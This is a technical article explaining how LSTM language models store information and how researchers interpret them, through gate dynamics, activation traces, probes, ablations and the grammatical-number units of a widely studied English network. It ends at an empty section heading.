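# Explaining recurrent neural network language models through their hidden-state dynamics and contextual decomposition

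## How a recurrent language model carries information from word to word

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Tokens are units of text, which can be characters, words or pieces of words, depending on the model. A recurrent language model reads one token at a time and keeps information about what it has read in a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at each step. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997.

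The numbers in that vector are unlabeled. After "the boys near the car", a well-trained LSTM usually gives the grammatical "greet" a higher probability than "greets", but one cannot tell why just by reading the values in its state. Researchers have developed two kinds of methods for finding out. One follows single activations, gates and whole states over time. The other, contextual decomposition, splits each state into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part involving anything else. Both start from the equations that the network computes at every token.

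### From a token to a prediction

A word-level model estimates $p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1)$, the probability of the word at position $t$ given all the words before it. Older n-gram models made this manageable by using only the last few words, typically four. A recurrent network has no such cut-off. Training adjusts its weights over millions of examples to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next, without any labels for grammatical categories such as noun or plural. The usual measure of success is perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 50 does as well as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely words at every step.

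The simplest recurrent network needs one equation for its hidden state $h$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the current token, a vector that the model learns for each entry in its vocabulary. $W$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, the same at every step, and tanh maps each result into the range from -1 to 1. The constant $b$ is usually called a bias, but Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, call it an intercept, which avoids confusion with the other biases a language model may have. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on the previous token and on $h_{t-2}$, the hidden state depends in principle on every token since the start of the text.

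In practice the simple network is hard to train over long distances. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by $V$ and by the slope of tanh. Over many steps the product tends to shrink towards nothing or to blow up. The LSTM addresses the shrinking with a second vector, the cell state $c$, which serves as the longer-lasting memory. Six equations define it:

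$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The sixth equation computes the hidden state from the updated cell state:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position. A unit is one position in these vectors, with its own gates, cell value and output.

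The vectors $f$, $i$ and $o$ are gates. The forget gate $f$ scales the old cell content, so a value of 1 keeps all of it and a value of 0 erases it. The candidate $g$ is new content, between -1 and 1, and the input gate $i$ determines how much of it enters the cell. The output gate $o$ controls how much of the cell shows up in the hidden state, which is used for both the prediction and the next step's gates. If a unit's cell holds 0.8 and the next word produces $f = 0.95$, $i = 0.1$ and $g = -0.5$, the new cell value is 0.76 - 0.05 = 0.71. This is a small change, even though the candidate has the opposite sign from the old content. With an output gate of 0.5, the unit's hidden value becomes about 0.31.

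The plus sign in the fifth equation lets an error signal travel back many steps along the cell state. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) explain in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* that the signal passes through a sum unchanged and continues until a forget gate close to 0 stops it. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler, related design with two gates and no separate cell state.

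Most LSTM language models stack two or three layers. The lower layer's hidden state replaces $x_t$ in the equations of the layer above, and each layer keeps its own $h$ and $c$. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei compared character-level networks with nearly equal numbers of parameters on the text of *War and Peace*. At one intermediate size, a two-layer LSTM reached a loss of 1.137 and a two-layer simple recurrent network reached 1.256 (lower is better). A second layer generally helped, while a third gave mixed results.

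The hidden state of the top layer produces the prediction:

$$z_t = D h_t + b_d, \qquad p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)$$

The vector $z_t$ holds one score, a logit, for each word in the vocabulary. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which yields probabilities that add up to 1. The ratio between two words' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "greet" exceeds that of "greets" by 1, "greet" is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other words' logits are. An explanation of the choice between the two verb forms therefore only has to account for the difference between their logits.

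### How the forget gate sets the length of memory

If nothing new enters a cell and its forget gate stays at a constant value $f$, the cell holds $f^t$ times its original content after $t$ steps. At $f = 0.9$, about 35% of the content remains after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. At $f = 0.99$, about 90% remains after ten steps and about 60% after fifty. When the gate is close to 1, a small increase in its value can therefore extend a memory from the length of a clause to that of a paragraph.

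Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, convert the forget gate's value $f$ into a timescale, $T = -1/\log f$, the number of steps in which the content shrinks by a factor of $e$ (to about 37%). The timescale is roughly 9.5 steps for a gate at 0.9 and 99.5 steps for a gate at 0.99. The derivation assumes zero input and ignores feedback through the hidden state, so the intercept $b_f$ alone determines the timescale. An intercept of about 2.2 gives a gate value of 0.9, and an intercept of about 4.6 gives 0.99. For real text, they average the gate's value over many test sequences.

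The network recomputes the forget gate at every token, so when it discards information can depend on the text. A gate may stay at 0.99 for eight words and drop to 0.05 at the ninth, erasing 95% of the content in that one step. An average gate value can hide this variation, which is what makes gates useful.

Different units have very different timescales, as the statistics of language would lead us to expect. The statistical dependence between words falls off with distance as a power law, which in the long run is much slower than the exponential decay of any single cell. A mixture of many exponentials can approximate a power law, and Mahto and colleagues worked out which mixture does. The timescales of an LSTM trained on English newspaper text were close to that mixture. When the researchers fixed the timescales to such a mixture in advance, perplexity fell from 61.4 to 59.7, with most of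 the improvement on rare words.

A more direct measurement also shows many short memories and a few long ones. Researchers present the same text after different contexts and measure how long a unit's activation continues to differ. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020), about 70% of 635 units in a word-level LSTM had a timescale under three words, and only about 13% had one over seven.

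### LSTMs in 2026

Transformers, which give each token direct access to earlier ones through attention, have displaced LSTMs in most language modelling, mainly because they train faster. A transformer processes all positions of a text in parallel, whereas an LSTM must finish one step before starting the next. Recurrence has since returned in newer designs such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. Open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 combine attention with a recurrent state of fixed size, as Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. The speed problem also looks less permanent now. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained an adapted LSTM with about 7 billion parameters in parallel and reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a comparable transformer. This required a simplified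 cell, in which the units of a layer no longer feed into one another.

LSTMs remain worth studying for their abilities and their interpretability. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) trained small models of 24 architectures on 16 synthetic tasks. LSTMs and GRUs were clearly ahead at state tracking, such as keeping a running total modulo 10, where the attention models scored close to zero. Both LSTMs and GRUs were poor at recalling and copying items from the context. LSTMs are attractive for interpretability because their persistent state is an explicit object in which one can follow information over time (*Parallel Recursive LSTM*, 2026).

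### The network most studies share

Much of the work on LSTM language models examines a single English network, which Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) released with *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. It has 650-dimensional embeddings and two LSTM layers of 650 units each. The researchers trained and validated it on 90 million tokens from Wikipedia, using one ninth for validation. Its vocabulary is the 50,000 most frequent words, and a single symbol replaces all others. The five best English LSTMs in that study had an average perplexity of 52.1, compared with 168.9 for a 5-gram model.

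The hidden and cell states of both layers contain 2,600 numbers in total. Anything the model retains from the beginning of a sentence has to pass through these numbers, and there are few enough of them to search unit by unit. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) number the units from 1 to 1,300 in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, with units 1 to 650 in the first layer and 651 to 1,300 in the second.

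When teams study the same network, researchers can take a unit that one team found by ablation and look it up in another team's results. The timescale measurements from 2020, for example, concern the same LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied. But a finding may be specific to one training run, so Lakretz and colleagues repeated their key analyses on versions with other random starting weights and settings. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes also obtained similar results on a second LSTM from another group. These checks are reassuring for English LSTMs but provide little evidence about other languages.

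### The number agreement task

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, however many words separate them. In "the boys near the car greet", the verb is plural because of "boys", although "car" is closer. Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg turned this into a test for neural networks in 2016. The model receives the sentence up to the verb, and its answer counts as correct if it gives the verb form that matches the subject a higher probability than the other form. Neither form needs to be the model's top prediction, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

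The most relevant version here places a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb. Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Each condition has a two-letter name. The first letter shows whether the subject is singular or plural, and the second shows the same for the intervening noun. The accuracies are for the shared network.

| Condition | Example | Accuracy |
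|---|---|---|
| SS | the boy near the car greets | 99.2% |
| SP | the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% |
| PS | the boys near the car greet | 92.0% |
| PP | the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% |

The network made no errors when nothing came between subject and verb. When the intervening noun differed in number from the subject, it did 7 to 12 points worse than when the two matched. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that when such a mismatched noun is present, language models in general, including newer ones, still do worse and take longer in training to reach their best performance.

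A model could score highly just by learning which nouns go with which verbs, for example that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To rule this out, Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, so that "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model's English accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 74.1%, while the accuracy of an LSTM that could see only five words at a time dropped from 70.2% to 58.2%. These scores are lower than those in the table because the sentences are harder and some of them allow either form. The English test uses only 41 original sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in Italian, Hebrew and Russian.

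A rule that copies the number of the nearest noun succeeds in SS and PP but fails in SP and PS. A rule that copies the number of the first noun succeeds in all four conditions without using sentence structure. Accuracy on these sentences therefore cannot show whether the network uses this shortcut or real syntax, which is a good reason to look inside the network.

### What a state contains, what the model uses, and where a prediction came from

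Suppose the network has processed "the boys near the car" and gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". We can ask whether its state contains the information that the subject is plural, whether the model uses that information to predict the verb, and which of the five words the preference for "greet" came from. Researchers often conflate these questions, but each needs different evidence.

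Researchers usually find out what a state contains with a diagnostic classifier, or probe. They record the hidden state at "car" for many sentences, label each recording by whether the subject is singular or plural, and train a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the state contains that information, but later computation may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls such unused information from earlier processing "leftover". In the experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered linguistic properties even from models that could not use those properties for their task.

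Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn what information it uses. Ablation sets a unit to a fixed value, usually zero, and measures how much the model's performance drops. Lakretz and colleagues ablated every unit in turn because, in their view, diagnostic classifiers give only indirect evidence about the mechanism. However, interventions can push a network into a state that ordinary text never produces, and some of the damage then results from how unusual that state is. Afendulev and colleagues raise this concern about their own experiments on hybrid models.

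Probes and interventions can also give conflicting results, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the state that represent the objects, but swapping in values from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the swap did change the answer even though probes found little there, so relying on probes alone would have meant picking the wrong layer.

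Neither method shows where a prediction came from. If ablating a unit ruins agreement, the model clearly uses that unit, but the ablation does not show which word supplied the unit's content. Attribution methods address this by giving each input word a score for its contribution to one prediction. Contextual decomposition, for example, divides the logit of "greet" into a part due to a chosen word such as "boys", a part involving everything else, and the output intercept. Part of a prediction may not come from any word, since the intercepts are the same for every sentence.

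The cell-state equation makes it hard to divide credit between words. In the product $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, the content of the cell may come from "boys" while the value of the gate depends on "near". If information about the plural reaches the verb because "near" kept the gate open, a method needs a rule for which of the two words gets the credit.

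## Activation plots and what single units reveal

The simplest way to study a recurrent network is to plot the values of its hidden units as it processes text. A researcher runs a text through the trained model and records one unit's value at every token, producing an activation trace. A convenient way to display the trace is to print the text and colour each token by the unit's value. If the colour switches at every quotation mark, for example, the unit may track whether a token is inside a quotation, and the researcher can test this hypothesis on new text.

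Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character by $\tanh(c)$, from red at -1 to blue at +1. This shows the cell's value before the output gate scales it, so a stretch of text can be solid blue even where the unit contributes nothing to the prediction. The colouring also makes large values hard to tell apart. Cell values of 3 and 6 become 0.995 and 0.99999, which look identical, although the larger value will take longer to decay.

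### Cells that track quotes, line length and indentation

It is easy to set weights by hand that make a cell track whether the text is inside a quotation, but in 2015 it was unclear whether ordinary training on real text would ever produce such weights. Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level LSTMs on two very different texts: *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of mostly plain English, and the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters full of brackets, comments and indented blocks.

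Several cells showed a clear pattern. One was high at the start of each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break, so its value indicated the length of the line so far. Others switched on inside quotations, inside comments and strings, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Another grew stronger as code was indented more deeply.

Such a trace does not show how the network produces the pattern. The line-length cell's value could fall in two ways. If the forget gate stays slightly below 1 and nothing new comes in, the cell loses a fixed percentage of its value per character. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate lets in a small negative amount each time, the cell loses a fixed amount per character. The two traces look similar over a short line, so telling them apart requires plotting the gates as well.

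The most surprising cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Training passed error signals back over only 100 characters, so no signal could link a closing quotation mark to an opening one 230 characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on patterns shorter than 100 characters and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible, because the network applies the same weights at the 200th character of a quotation as at the 50th. Without new input, however, the cell would have to forget very slowly. A constant forget gate of 0.99 would leave only 10% of its content after 230 characters, while a gate of 0.999 would leave about 79%. A cell that forgets faster could also stay on that long if the input gate kept adding to its content.

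A comparison with n-gram models indicates that such long memories improve predictions. An n-gram model that saw only the previous 20 characters had a loss of 1.195 on *War and Peace*, against 1.077 for the best recurrent network. The LSTM also did better than the 20-character model on special characters that depend on distant context. Because these comparisons measure the whole network, they do not tie the gain to any particular cell.

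### How often the gates are open or closed

Coloured text shows one cell at a time. For an overview, Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate came close to its limits on the test text. They call a gate left-saturated when its value is below 0.1 and right-saturated when it is above 0.9. Their scatter plot shows each gate as a point whose coordinates are the fractions of time it is left-saturated and right-saturated.

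Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time. When $f$ is close to 1, the cell equation reduces to

$$c_t \approx c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

so the cell keeps a running sum of everything the input gate has let in. Karpathy and colleagues describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators, which remember their values for very long periods.

That reading needs care because a cell whose forget gate stays just above the 0.9 cut-off still loses nearly all its old content within 50 characters. The fractions, like average gate values, also hide brief closures. A quote cell that clears itself once every 200 characters has an open forget gate 99.5% of the time, so in the scatter plot it is hard to distinguish from a cell that never clears itself.

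No forget gate was consistently closed, so every cell made some use of its past, and no output gate was permanently open or shut. In the upper two layers of the LSTM, many gates worked almost like on-off switches, while those in the first layer mostly stayed in the middle of their range. The researchers saw this in all their models and could not explain it. In the first layer of a GRU, the gate that replaces old content with new was rarely below 0.1. The researchers inferred that the layer barely uses its previous state, but the threshold alone does not establish that, since a value of 0.2 would still keep 80% of the old state at each step.

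### Searching for text that produces a similar state

Looking at cells one by one favours patterns that the researcher already has in mind, and it misses patterns that the network spreads over several units. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that starts from a stretch of text instead. The user marks a span, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold $\ell$. A unit counts as "on" at a word if its value is at least $\ell$. The tool collects the set $S_1$ of units that are on throughout the span. The user can narrow this set by requiring the units to be off at the word just before or after the span.

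The tool then searches a large text for other spans with a similar pattern. For a candidate span from position $a$ to position $b$, it collects the units that are on throughout:

$$S_2 = \{k : h_{t,k} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

It ranks candidates by how many units $S_1$ and $S_2$ share, and breaks ties in favour of candidates with fewer additional units on. The user sees the top 50, with annotations such as parts of speech if the data include them. The vector can be the hidden state or the cell state, and Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with. A unit that marks something by becoming strongly negative counts as off, which is a weakness of this definition of "on".

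The researchers tested the method on a case with a known answer by training an LSTM with two layers of 300 units on an artificial language. The language consists of parentheses nested up to four deep and digits that give the current depth, so a 3 can appear only inside three open parentheses. The states changed mainly at parentheses. When the researchers selected an opening parenthesis followed by a 4, they found several units that were on at that depth. The matches were other passages at depth four and varied in length.

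Results on English were less tidy but still useful. In a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting a span that began with "has invited" returned unfinished verb phrases. A few good matches could be luck, so Strobelt and colleagues computed the on-off pattern for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus. When they projected the patterns into two dimensions, the two kinds of phrase fell into separate regions. This extends the finding beyond a few chosen examples, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information in its states.

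In the same study, single units in text models were rarely interpretable, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Units were much easier to interpret in a model that predicted the next chord in pop and rock songs, where a single unit could switch on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved.

### Describing a unit by the words that change it

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that each word generally changed almost every unit in the networks it studied, and that each unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. Its tool, RNNVis, therefore summarises a unit by its average response to each word in the vocabulary.

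The method begins with the change in the hidden state at each step, $\Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. If the state starts at zero, these changes add up to the final state. For an output word with weights $u$, the logit without its intercept is therefore

$$u \cdot h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u \cdot \Delta h_t$$

The change in a unit's value at step $t$ can be treated as the contribution of the word at that step. But the same word causes different changes in different contexts, so Ming and colleagues use the expected response, which is the average change in a unit when the network reads a given word. They then describe each unit by the words with the largest expected responses. Their tool, RNNVis, also groups units with the words they respond to, so readers can survey hundreds of units at once.

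Averaging a unit's response over contexts loses information about how that response depends on what came before. Suppose a unit has the value 0 outside quotations and 0.8 inside them, and the text uses the same mark to open and close a quotation. The mark raises the unit by 0.8 half the time and lowers it by 0.8 the other half, so the expected response is zero, even though the mark is the only character that affects the unit. RNNVis is therefore better suited to units that respond to particular words regardless of context.

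### The sentiment unit

Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever (2017) used labelled examples to find the best-known readable unit in a recurrent language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the standard LSTM, with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network read the text one byte at a time and received no sentiment labels. They then trained a classifier to predict from the network's state whether a review was positive or negative, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. One unit stood out with a very large weight. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave an accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

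They also fixed the unit's value while the model generated text. A positive value produced favourable reviews, and a negative value produced unfavourable ones. The rest of the network therefore responds to the unit, which the accuracy figures could not have shown. It is less certain how far the result generalises, because in a corpus of product reviews, whether the writer liked the product affects much of the text that follows, so keeping track of it is unusually useful for prediction.

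### What a trace leaves open

Published traces can mislead because they are chosen from many units. If a passage has ten stretches, alternately inside and outside quotations, a unit that is high or low at random in each stretch has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the quotations perfectly. A network with 1,300 units, such as the one used in most agreement studies, would have about one perfect match by chance, and more if the researcher also looks for matches with line breaks, verbs or names. Real units are not random in this way, but the calculation shows why a pattern in one passage is only a hypothesis. The 230-character quote cell is more convincing than most, because a unit would rarely stay steady for so long and then switch at the right character by chance.

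A unit can also track a property consistently only because it responds to something correlated with that property. Dialogue in a novel contains more questions and more uses of "I" than narration does, so a unit that responds to conversational language will look like a quote detector in most passages. Texts that separate the two, such as a quoted legal document, would help tell them apart. Even a true quote detector may have no influence on the model's output. Testing for influence requires an intervention like the one on the sentiment unit, or the ablations Lakretz and colleagues used to find the number units 776 and 988.

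How much a unit matters to a prediction depends on its outgoing weights as well as its value. In the top layer, unit $k$ contributes

$$h_{t,k}\,(D_{\text{greet},k} - D_{\text{greets},k})$$

to the difference between the two logits. With a value of 0.8 and weights of 1.5 and -0.5, the contribution is 1.6, which makes "greet" about five times as probable relative to "greets". If both weights are 1.5, the contribution is zero, however closely the trace follows the number of the subject. The unit may still affect later predictions through the next step's gates and candidates. A plot of the unit on its own shows none of this.

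Looking only at when a unit is active can miss what its output does, as an example from a transformer shows. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that raises the probability of "John". It does so both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, two contexts with nothing obvious in common. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John.

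### Are single neurons the right unit of analysis?

Researchers have disagreed for years about what single units reveal, and the debate intensified again in autumn 2026. It mostly concerns transformers, where "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP, the small feed-forward network that each layer applies to every token separately.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, a property known as polysemanticity. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing among other examples a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts that rarely occur together. If that is right,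 researchers first have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) still analyzes single neurons, but splits each neuron's activity into several meanings and explains each one separately.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata, who co-wrote some of the early papers on polysemantic neurons, now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. He argues that most neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts have spread from one concept to related ones, as when a detector for "iy" grows to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself". A preliminary audit of the transformer Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative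 activations separately, as two poles, and found that about 90% of poles had one main function.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, and that it shifts with how many weak activations one includes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the figure is not cleanly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI found interpretable in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Cammarata's new count on GPT-2 XL itself is a closer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts it at about 70% of a random sample of 500, though the tools and the standard of judgement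 have changed since 2023.

Predictions are a better test than labels, because a description vague enough to cover everything predicts little. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to another model. The second model could tell passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, simulating the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description alone recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

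Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, support the neuron view with a narrower claim. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions, as the "John" neuron does. They explain that an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running state, so it makes sense to ask what a neuron contributes rather than what triggers it.

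Even if every neuron were readable, explaining one prediction might involve a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of the most active neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Single behaviours can need far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. It also found that neurons describe a transformer's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

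These studies cover transformers and, in Cammarata's case, also an image network, so it is uncertain how much of the argument applies to LSTMs. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of Goodfire's results to transfer to unpublished architectures, but perhaps not to fully recurrent ones. An MLP neuron recomputes its value at every token, whereas an LSTM has a separate forget gate for each unit and can hold one unit's value for 200 characters while overwriting another's at every step. There is therefore reason to expect an LSTM to use a separate unit for information that must last on its own schedule, such as whether a quotation is still open. The noun phrases that Strobelt and colleagues matched last only a few words, and their pattern was spread over several units.

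## Tracing grammatical number through gates and ablations

An LSTM has to keep the number of a subject for a limited time. In "the boys near the car greet", the network needs the plural of "boys" when it predicts the verb and has little use for it afterwards. Lakretz and colleagues worked out in detail how the shared English network does this. They found the responsible units by ablation, plotted the gates to see how these units store number, and examined the weights to see what controls them.

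### Two units out of 1,300

The researchers repeated the agreement tests with each of the 1,300 units set to zero in turn. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to around 50% on the hardest sentences, where the intervening noun differs in number from the subject. A dash in the table means accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Condition | Example | Intact network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
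|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| SP | the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| PS | the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| PP | the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. Removing 776 lowered accuracy by about 21 points even when both nouns were plural, although a network could get those sentences right by copying the number of the nearest noun.

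The effect of an ablation also depended on the distance between subject and verb. When the verb came directly after the subject, or after one or two adverbs, no single ablation did much harm. With three words in between, as in "the boy openly and deliberately greets", removing 988 lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 82%, and removing 776 had a similar effect on the plural version. On real sentences from the test set that Linzen and colleagues introduced, removing 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing 988 had no comparable effect. A search that used only natural sentences would probably have missed 988, the singular unit.

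### How a number unit stores its value

To carry the singular from "boy" to the verb in "the boy near the cars greets", a unit can go through five steps:

1. At "boy", the candidate $g$ encodes number by taking different values for singular and plural nouns.
2. The input gate opens at "boy" and then closes, so that "cars" cannot get in. In the singular unit, it opens only if the subject is singular.
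3. The forget gate drops to 0 at "boy", which clears out old content, and then stays at 1 until the verb.
4. The cell therefore keeps the same value across "near the cars".
5. The output gate opens at "cars", the last word before the verb, because this is where the network predicts the verb.

Averaged over many sentences, the measured gates of both units followed this scheme, except that the input gate had only partly closed at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns. In "the school buses", the second noun determines the subject's number, so closing the gate right after "school" would be too early. In a phrase like "the boy near the cars", the delay does no harm because the word after the subject is not a noun.

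The delay may also help explain why the singular unit's cell value is below -1 by the time the network predicts the verb. A single write adds $i_t g_t$, which lies between -1 and 1, so one write into an empty cell cannot produce such a value. Either the cell keeps some older content or it receives more than one write, which a gate that closes late would allow.

Storing number is only useful if it changes the prediction, which depends on a unit's output weights. For the two number units, the weights to singular and plural verb forms fell into separate groups, while two arbitrarily chosen units showed no such separation. The singular unit stores a singular subject as a negative value and has negative weights to singular verbs, so the product is positive and raises the logits of those verbs. This evidence is independent of the ablations and links the stored value directly to the choice of verb.

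### The unit that controls the timing

The gates of the number units have to open and close at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units track the structure of the sentence and control this timing. They looked for these units using syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are", because the subject phrase is complete by then.

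Words late in a sentence tend to be deeper in its syntactic structure, so a unit that counted words could be mistaken for one that tracks syntax. To prevent this, the researchers sampled words evenly across combinations of position and depth. They then trained a linear regression, a close relative of the diagnostic classifier, to predict depth from the hidden state, and it explained about 85% of the variation. A small set of units had unusually large weights, and removing the whole set hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random sets of the same size. The effect was clear in SP and borderline in PS (p = 0.052).

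One unit in this set, 1150, had a very regular activation trace. Its cell value rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped sharply right after that verb. This also happened when a relative clause with its own verb intervened, so the unit does not simply reset at the first verb. The other units in the set had no easily readable pattern.

Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the number units. After the researchers scaled each incoming weight by how active the sending unit becomes, the weights from 1150 to the forget gates of 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean, and those to the input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. When 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, these effects reverse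 and the units can store new information.

One strong connection can change a forget gate substantially. In a rough calculation where all the other inputs to the gate add up to 0, a contribution of 3 from unit 1150 raises the gate value from 0.5 to 0.95, and a contribution of -3 lowers it to 0.05. In the real network the other inputs do not cancel out, so 1150 influences the gates without fully determining them. The ablations in this part of the study removed the syntax units as a group, so the evidence for 1150 in particular comes only from its trace and its weights.

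While storing a number, each of the two number units also pushes the other's input and forget gates towards closing, because its value is then negative and its connections to those gates are positive. The output layer is therefore less likely to receive a singular and a plural signal at once.

### Short-range units follow the latest noun

Since no single ablation affected the easy sentences, Lakretz and colleagues looked for a second store of number elsewhere in the network. They trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the cell state at the subject, then applied it without retraining at every later word to test whether the information was still there in the same form. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect classification, 0.5 for guessing and 0 when every answer is reversed. All the test sentences had an intervening noun of the opposite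 number.

Classifiers that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 did well throughout. A classifier that used all the other units also did well for several words, up to the second "the" in "the boy near the cars", but its AUC fell to zero around "cars". This means that these units then encoded the number of "cars" in the same way they had encoded the number of "boy". If they had lost the information, the AUC would have settled near 0.5.

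Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units in the second layer, whose output weights separate singular from plural verbs as those of units 776 and 988 do. Removing all ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. The network therefore stores the number of the latest noun across several units, and the number of the subject in a longer dependency in very few. These signals can conflict. The long-range units almost always favored the correct verb form even when the network chose the wrong one, so the short-range units may have caused many of the errors. The researchers observed this informally and left the interaction between the two groups of units to future work.

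### When zero means "plural"

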